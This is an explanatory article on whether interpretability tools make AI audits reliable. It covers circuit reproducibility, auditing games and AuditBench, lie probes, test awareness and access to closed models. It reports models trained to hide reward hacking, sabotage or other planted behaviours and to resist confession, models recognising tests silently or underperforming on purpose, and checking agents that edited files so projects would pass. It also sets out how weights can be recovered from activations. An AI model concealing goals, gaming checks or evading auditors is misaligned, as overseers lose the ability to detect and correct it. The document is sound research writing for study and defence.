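An audit is of little use if a second competent auditor would reach a different conclusion using the same model and tool. In Al Zami and colleagues' lie-detection work, moving a probe to a different layer nearly reversed the order of the replies. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for circuits. To find a circuit, an analyst must choose how to score the model's connections, how to disable the rest of the model, which prompts to use and how many connections to keep. Published work offers several reasonable options for each choice.

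### One behaviour, thousands of analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried combinations of these options on GPT-2 small. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A circuit is a subset of the model's 32,491 edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component.

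Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score the edges | 7 |
| What to put in place of a disabled edge's signal | 7 |
| How to alter the prompt for the comparison run | 4 |
| Which metric to judge the circuit by | 4 |
| How strict a threshold to set for its size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

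Two of the replacement signals don't use an altered prompt, so the full grid had 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 each produced one.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might file under the EU AI Act. In the main version, the statement gives the layers where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because variation in its output would have been impossible to separate from differences between the circuits.

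The flip rate is the probability that two analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If $N$ analyses produce statements and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)} .$$

Suppose ten auditors study a model, and eight report "early layers" while two report "late layers". There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ways to pick one auditor and then another. Both say "early" in $8 \times 7 = 56$ of them and "late" in $2 \times 1 = 2$, so the share of pairs that disagree is $F = 1 - 58/90$, or about 0.36.

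Mahale measured a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. A company could have filed either statement and defended every step of the analysis behind it.

### A rule for filing

Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file such evidence only if the commonest statement is common enough:

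$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N} \geq 1 - \alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of dissenting analyses that the regulator will tolerate. The company would list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then run every combination and report how many agree. The regulator would not have to decide which choice is correct.

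Mahale set three tolerances in advance, which require the most common statement to have a share of at least 95%, 90% or 80%. The share for IOI was 41.1%, below all three thresholds. The simplest statement Mahale tested had only two possible versions, and it also fell below all three, at 72.9%.

The ten auditors in the example would pass at the loosest tolerance, even though two of them picked at random would disagree more than a third of the time. The result also depends on the company's list of options, so someone would have to check that the company hadn't raised the agreement by leaving out inconvenient ones. If all the options share a flaw, the analyses can agree and still be wrong.

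An auditor could apply the same rule to a probe by varying the layer, tokens and training questions, then reporting how many versions lead to the same conclusion.

### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A third had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. This range of sizes affects most of the headline results. For example, the findings "late layers, sparse" and "early layers, distributed" may conflict less than they seem, because a 10-edge circuit near the model's output could be part of a 10,000-edge circuit that lies mostly in earlier layers.

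It also affects the overlap between circuits. Mahale measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, and reports a median of 4%. But a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot score above 0.1%. Just over half of all pairs differ in size by a factor of at least 20, according to the sizes Mahale lists, so the median could not have been above 5% even if every larger circuit had contained every smaller one.

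The flip rate falls a long way when the comparison is restricted to similar analyses:

| Analyses compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and the statement mentions only the layers | 27.1% |

The last row is the most informative for an auditor who wants to know where in the model a behaviour arises. Its flip rate, 27.1%, is still above the 20% threshold for concern that Mahale set before running the analyses. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed on 38.2% of pairs, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. However, the 27.1% includes circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which all led to the same statement. For each smaller size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%, and small circuits are the ones a person could hope to read.

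Standardizing any one of the seven choices would not solve the problem. The metric mattered most, but fixing it still left 59.4%. Fixing the replacement signal left 70.1%, even though that choice and the way of altering the prompt together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size. Standardizing the choices that change the circuits most would therefore do little to make auditors' statements agree.

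The study covers one small model and one task. The threshold removed 52.3% of the analyses, including 78% of those that used one metric but almost none of those that used another, so the second metric accounts for more than half of those that remained. As of August 2026, Mahale had published a plan for a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run it.

### Why the circuits differ

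Results vary partly because an edge's importance changes from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that estimates the effects from gradients, it was often larger than the mean. A circuit-finding program averages these scores and keeps the edges above a cut-off, so a slightly different set of prompts can move many edges above or below it.

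Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts from the same collection and ran the whole search again on each. Across three small models and three tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 80%. Changing the settings could reduce the overlap further. On one task, two versions of the same method found circuits in a Llama model that overlapped by less than 9%, yet reproduced the model's answers with similar error rates of 19% and 20%.

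Better estimates can remove some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved EAP-IG, a popular version of EAP that changes the input gradually from an altered prompt to the original and takes a gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs in that step:

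$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k) .$$

Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 10, and rises to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of $\frac{1}{2}(10 + 1) = 5.5$. CEAP gives $10 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, because the activation moved only when the gradient was 1. When the team drew new prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

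Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found variation that no estimator can remove. On a grammar task, GPT-2 small used almost completely separate circuits for two groups of sentence patterns. An auditor's circuit might therefore apply only to the kinds of sentence the auditor tested. Méloux and colleagues had found that rewording the prompts changed the circuits little, with an average overlap of 80%. But they did not reword the grammar task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole sets of prompts, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits for single sentences.

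### When different circuits do the same job

Two auditors can find different circuits without disagreeing about the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and searched for a circuit for each band.

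In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two searches on the same band of words found circuits that overlapped by only 39%, barely more than the 37% overlap between circuits for different bands. The circuits also mostly worked on other bands' words, so they were less specialised than the low overlap between bands suggested. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands' circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. As a check, the team trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference. The team concludes that many sets of edges can carry out the same computation, and that the search program keeps one of them more or less by accident.

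If the same is true of IOI, the flip rate partly measures which of several equivalent circuits the program happened to keep. Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

So Mahale's circuits are not interchangeable, but this is weak evidence against Makou and colleagues. Mahale's smallest circuits got about 51% of examples right and agreed with one another on 52%, about what coin flips would give, so they hardly perform the task. The largest got 95% right and agreed on 92%, so they differed only in their few mistakes. Makou and colleagues found their main set of circuits with one search method, and nearly all of those circuits kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

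Auditors who find different circuits should run each circuit on the other auditor's prompts before reporting a disagreement, keeping only the edges that the search selected. A common, more lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, and Makou and colleagues found that this test could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Equivalent circuits would still be a problem for a statement like "this behaviour arises in the early layers". If another circuit in a different part of the model produces the same behaviour, the statement is true of one circuit but not of the model as a whole.

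### Carrying a finding to another model

An auditor may want to rely on a finding from a model other than the one being audited, but the best-known attempt to check such a finding shows that this is hard. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," before the model wrote the next line. When Anthropic injected the feature for a different word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

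In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried a similar experiment on four open-weight models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using six open cross-layer transcoders. The injection again worked at only one position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyming word, not the line break. When Gemma 2 2B still had the whole line to write, injecting "around" at the line break made it begin the line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, but did not redirect the rhyme.

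Jacopin then repeated the test without a transcoder. He replaced Gemma's whole residual stream at the line break with one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The model switched to that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, a difference that could be due to chance.

Jacopin describes the planning as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger, and he notes that Hanna and Ameisen found planning in open Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale. He also had to look for features differently. Anthropic traced them back from a finished line, while Jacopin searched for features whose output favours a certain word, which tends to find features that make the model write that word immediately.

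Small choices had large effects here too. Replacing one injected feature with another raised the word's probability from 3.5 to 33,860 times its normal level, though it stayed below 1%. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and Anthropic's paper did not specify a strength. In an earlier version of his paper, Jacopin concluded that the small models improvise their rhymes, but he withdrew that conclusion after reviewers objected.

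Auditors also need to decide what counts as finding the same component in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests that components can match in their function, their position, when they develop in training, how they connect to other components, or how their parameters are arranged. He compared nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models, where runs of the same model differed only in their random seed. Attention heads that attend to the previous token developed at about the same stage in every run, but their positions varied more. If a developer retrains a model, an auditor should therefore look for a component with the same function instead of returning to the layer and head named in the old report.

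### Can anyone rerun the analysis?

Sometimes a second auditor cannot repeat the first one's work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that rerun interpretability research and check it against a list of requirements. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

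Most of the failures were problems with running the code, such as missing packages, and even needlessly repeated code could count as a failure, so this does not mean that over 90% of the conclusions were wrong. But some problems did affect the findings. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it covered only the first 20 examples. The correlation for the full set was 0.72. Another said that its results strongly supported a hypothesis, even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. One of the human projects lacked the code for two of its published experiments.

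MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they missed. It took about an hour or less per project, while the reviewers took 2.2 hours on average. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project, so the comparison is not very independent. The agents also needed supervision, because in early runs they sometimes edited the files they were checking so that a project would pass.

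An auditor could use such a tool to catch mistakes before publishing a report. But even if the code runs correctly, another reasonable analysis might give a different answer. All 7,561 of Mahale's analyses ran, but their results did not agree.

### What could reduce the disagreement?

Auditors can prevent some disputes by recording exactly what they did. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which saves a circuit with the model's name, the task, the search method and its settings, and a score for each component. A second auditor can reload the circuit or repeat the whole analysis from one settings file. The code is public, but its licence is source-available, not open-source.

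CircuitKIT also addresses disagreements about metrics by running up to six checks on each circuit. In a test of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, one circuit scored a perfect 1.00 when the team replaced the rest of the model's signals with those from an altered prompt, but only 0.22 when they set those signals to zero. Two auditors would have reached opposite verdicts if one had run only the first check and the other only the second. Another search method found a circuit that scored well on both checks, but its top 15 components included none of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified for this task.

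A shared benchmark can help when the choice of search method is the problem. *MIB* (2025) compares interpretability methods, and its results favor attribution methods, the family that includes EAP-IG. But rankings can change with the task and the format. In Makou and colleagues' copying task, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG did better in CircuitKIT's test on IOI, scoring 1.00 on the first check to ACDC's 0.21. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low score to the fixed number of components they allowed, which does not suit that method. An auditor should test the candidate methods on a task similar to the one in the audit.

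Other disagreements arise when auditors combine several libraries and lose track of which part of the model a name refers to. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework built on nnterp and nnsight. An analysis in Murano is a list of steps, each of which declares the results it needs and produces. Steps refer to parts of the model by standard addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` is the query vector (which determines what the head looks for) of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token.

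A repeat of Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment in Murano scored 0.88, close to the original 0.85, but probe accuracy differed by up to 10.5 percentage points. Murano's saved results can also be incomplete, because it skips types of results it can't save, usually with a warning, so auditors should publish their code along with the saved files. nnsight's intervention graph could also have served as a record, but current versions no longer use it.

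None of these tools can determine which analytic choices are reasonable. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose that the field decide this together. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform at any time, and experts would turn the practices that hold up into guidelines. Another system would track the arguments that each claim depends on, so that when one result fails, an auditor could see which other claims are in doubt. The guidelines could close the main gap in Mahale's filing rule, because the list of analyses to run would no longer come from the company that wants to pass the audit.

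## Do the tools help auditors find hidden problems?

Researchers test auditing tools by planting a problem in a model and asking investigators to find it, without telling them what the problem is. They can then compare how often investigators succeed with different tools. A real audit can't be used to measure how good the tools are, because nobody knows what the auditor missed.

### The auditing game

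Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They used the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in the system that grades its answers, and they also trained it to keep this aim secret. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three successful teams had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts through an API.

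The result seems to favour white-box access, but it doesn't separate the effect of having the parameters from the effect of having the training data. A team could have found the hidden aim by searching the data, without examining any activations. Only one team failed, so skill or luck could also explain the failure. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering earlier attempts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the same game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, so this test doesn't isolate the tools'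 effect either. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, which probably inflated the success rate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. These agents found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. So reading a model's internals can sometimes be enough to find the cause, at least for this one model and with a tool that the model's developer built.

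### AuditBench

Comparing tools properly takes many models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third argues against specific laws to regulate AI.

The team made four models for each behaviour, planting it in two with example conversations that showed it and in the other two with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method used only examples of good denials. The other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what not to do, and worked better.

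The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it named up to ten possible behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. With 16 runs for each model and configuration, that makes

$$56 \times 13 \times 16 = 11{,}648 \text{ runs.}$$

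This is a generous definition of success, since an agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still win.

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent questions the model. Prefilling forces a reply to begin with certain words. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once.

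| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

These are revised figures. The original announcement of *AuditBench* in February 2026 gave about 37% for chat alone.

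The five white-box tools were steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, the logit lens, activation oracles, and Goodfire's public SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B. They helped most on the easiest group, models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations, with the same training against confession, it barely changed, from 33.5% to 34.4%. On the models with KTO training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points on one group and 3.8 on the other.

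The black-box tools' lead also depends on how the team trained the models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group. A model that learned from documents about its own hidden behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text, but an auditor can't count on a real model to do this. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had KTO training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

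The best tools also require more than ordinary chat access. The auditor must be able to start the model's reply, write in the user's turn or remove the chat format, but doesn't need access to the model's activations.

### How an agent can miss good evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. A judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each tool's output pointed towards it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, for three main reasons.

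The agent didn't try plain text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. With prefilling, the agent often forced the model to begin with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it took these decisions away from the agent.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it went on to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

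The agent could also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for this kind of cheating. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing an unknown one, so a tool can seem more useful in a demonstration than it is in an audit.

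When the agent did follow up a clue, the tools could make a large difference. On one of the models that oppose AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools each raised it to 15.

### Would a stronger investigator do better?

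Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small Anthropic model from 2025, so a more capable agent might get more from the same tools. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and gave it the tool's output directly, which removed one possible source of failure.

One experiment used 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned to give none. GPT-5.1 had to work out a model's rule from ten of its decisions and the output of one tool. A second model then used GPT-5.1's version of the rule to predict 90 more decisions.

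| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model about itself worked best when it answered truthfully. When it didn't, gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and circuit tracing, which used Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries, gave no reliable benefit.

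Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because gradient methods can show which facts the rule uses, while most of the other tools mainly showed which facts were in the text, and GPT-5.1 could already read those.

They also derive a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best possible accuracy with the given information, then

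$$0 \leq \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

$I$ measures how much the auditor can learn about the decision from the tool but not from the other evidence. If $I$ is 0.02, the tool can improve accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is close to zero and even a perfect tool adds almost nothing. Interpretability tools are therefore most valuable for models whose explanations an auditor can't trust.

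The test used a small model and simple rules, and the investigator couldn't choose its own questions. Still, a coding agent that spent about 25 hours trying 78 improvements beat RelP by only 1 or 2 points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that activation oracles and similar tools have not yet given AI investigators clear gains. So a weak investigator probably doesn't fully explain the AuditBench results.

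An obvious next test is to try natural language autoencoders, which did well in the auditing game, on AuditBench. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes an attempt by someone using the released code. Even with a more expressive tool, someone has to decide what the agent sees. Giving it an explanation of every token wasn't feasible, so the author selected tokens by how well the autoencoder had reconstructed them.

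### How much access does lie detection need?

Goyal and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the auditor already knows what to look for. They trained small neural networks as probes to detect lies in four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave the auditor only the text of the reply, then added a summary of the word probabilities, and then added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

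The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is $5/6$, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so an auditor can't use it to decide where to set the threshold or to predict how many honest replies will be flagged as lies.

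The probe always received the hidden layer nearest the output first. That layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each layer after it added 0.01 or less. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit from one layer. This doesn't show that the layer nearest the output is best, because no other layer was tested first. Boxo and colleagues got their best results from middle layers.

More data made up for only some of the missing access. Probes without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while probes with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with only 100. Full access helped more on Mistral, where it raised the score from 0.78 with text alone to 0.99, than on Gemma, where it raised it from 0.91 to 0.99.

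These results apply only to the kind of lie in the training data, where the system prompt told the model to deceive. When the team tested the same probes on other kinds, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changes its normal answer, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. The probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. More training data usually made them slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, and deeper access did the same on some kinds. An auditor looking for a new kind of deception should therefore not rely on a probe's published score.

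Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other audit tasks on small classifiers. In one, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between the average predictions for two groups. This gap depends only on the model's outputs, so access to the model's internals hardly helped. This access reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough.

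In the other task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect this from the query and the response. With only the final prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 however much data the auditor had, because the false answers looked as plausible as real ones. The model's raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps more information about the input. An auditor who suspects this kind of cheating may therefore need early layers that would help little in detecting lies.

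### What developers have found in their own models

In its 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic mainly reported findings from an agent that held hundreds of conversations with the model at once. By 2026, Anthropic's internal tools were also producing findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and the explanations showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, the explanations revealed unspoken reasoning about how a grader would score the answer.

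Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the team checked whether the explanations changed as expected. The explanations mentioned tests more often for test transcripts than for real users' conversations, and less often after the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

The tool also helped trace an ordinary training fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the team changed vodka to champagne. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

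Outsiders can't repeat these investigations on Claude, but they could use the released autoencoders to look for similar problems in open-weight models. Anyone who can send prompts can also repeat the test that changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt. But the evidence that settled the Russian case was in the training data, which few developers publish even when they release a model's parameters.

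Outsiders have also found signs that models recognize tests without saying so, and they did this without looking inside the models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked Claude about an interaction afterwards. When asked, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. This evidence is useful and easy to collect, but the question itself may have made the model think of a test.

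Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether public methods could detect a model recognising a test as it happened. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. When the model was told in the system prompt that the conversation was not a test, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of answers on every set of prompts. When it was told that the conversation was a test, the rate usually rose sharply, from 5.0% to 94.3% on one set of harmful requests.

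The team then tried to predict the symbol from activations that the model computed before writing it. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which is related to the logit lens and approximates the effect of the remaining layers. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC was 0.717 for the best version of the lens, 0.661 for the best probe and 0.632 for the best oracle. On one set, all three were close to chance.

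These scores may understate what the methods can do. The symbol mostly followed the format of exam questions. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one multiple-choice exam but seldom on harmful requests, even though the original model's output sometimes described those requests as tests. A detector of a broader idea of "being tested" could therefore disagree with the symbol and still be right. The team also didn't try a natural language autoencoder. Still, an auditor using any of these methods as they stand would have little reason to trust a reading from a single conversation.

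### The case for each kind of audit

Black-box methods have the better record of finding unknown problems. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for a researcher, who had two hours to judge all five models and identified each one correctly. The tester's reports had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single transcripts usually described the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when summarising thousands of them.

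However, the researcher normally does this job at Anthropic, so an outsider might not have done as well. These saboteurs were also not trained to hide, and hiding can defeat this kind of test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

The best argument for white-box tools is that a model's internal computations should be harder to disguise than its words. AuditBench offers little support for this so far. The team trained the models to resist questioning, not internal inspection, yet the white-box tools lost their advantage on the models with the stronger training. In a comment on the *AuditBench* announcement, one reader called the result "a meaningful negative update" on the use of interpretability for auditing. Another agreed that today's methods hardly beat black-box ones, but argued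 that researchers have explored only a small part of what internal access makes possible.

Results differ a lot between tools. Steering towards honesty did harm, sparse autoencoders rarely helped, and gradient methods gave modest gains. Natural language autoencoders did best in the auditing game, but outsiders have barely tested them. Sheshadri and colleagues mention work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred what the fine-tuning was about more accurately than agents that could only question the model. An auditor could use this method if the developer supplied the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, although it may work less well when a problem develops gradually over a long training run.

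For now, an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong should usually start by running many varied prompts and personally reading the most suspicious transcripts. The auditor can then use interpretability tools to find further questions or help answer a specific one. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can also plant a known problem in a copy and check whether the tool finds it. It would be wise to plant the problem in several ways, because *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method strongly affects how easy such test models are to interpret.

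## Can outsiders use these tools on closed models?

An auditor can plant a test problem in a copy of an open-weight model, but nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model because they can't copy it. The open-source libraries all need a loaded model because their hooks attach to its internal components.

An auditor would need more than a closed model's parameters to use these tools. The model may run on private code instead of Hugging Face's, so the auditor would need the developer's help to find its parts. Someone would also have to train new feature dictionaries, because the published ones don't fit closed models. Cooperating would therefore take work, and the developer also has a reason to hesitate, because activations can reveal the model's design and even some of its parameters.

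### What activations give away

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z = Wh$. Each row of $W$ belongs to one token in the vocabulary. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers. An auditor sees that one token gets a logit of 5 when $h = (1, 1)$ and a logit of 1 when $h = (1, -1)$. If the token's row is $(w_1, w_2)$, then

$$w_1 + w_2 = 5, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = 1,$$

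so the row is $(3, 2)$. In a real model, $h$ has $d$ numbers, where $d$ is usually several thousand. With $d$ independent readings as the columns of a matrix $H$, and the matching logits as the columns of $Z$, the auditor can recover the whole matrix:

$$W = Z H^{-1}.$$

Each token provides a reading, so a few long transcripts could be enough. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but more readings reduce the error. The same calculation works for any matrix in the model if the auditor can read its inputs and outputs. Using gradients is faster, because the gradient of a token's logit with respect to $h$ is that token's row of $W$.

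An outsider can work out the width $d$ of a model's vectors from its logits, without seeing activations. Every set of logits is a combination of the $d$ columns of $W$, so at most $d$ sets are independent, however many the outsider collects. Counting the independent sets gives the width. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) cite research that used log-probabilities this way, and warn that activations and gradients could let an evaluator recover more.

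How much information about the model leaks depends on what the auditor is allowed to read. A tool that can read every operation in the model provides the pairs of inputs and outputs needed to solve for a weight matrix, whereas the residual stream at one middle layer reveals the model's width but not those pairs.

### Five ways to grant access

A developer could offer an API that returns a model's activations. The auditor sends a text and names a layer, and the developer's server runs the model and returns the activation vectors for that layer. The parameters stay on the server, and the auditor can analyse the vectors on their own computers with open-source code. But the developer sees every test question, and the auditor can't easily tell whether the vectors came from the model that customers use. Attackers also gain a reason to target the auditor's computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier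 AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that remote access exposes credentials over the internet, and that an attacker who stole them might be able to copy the parameters, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor.

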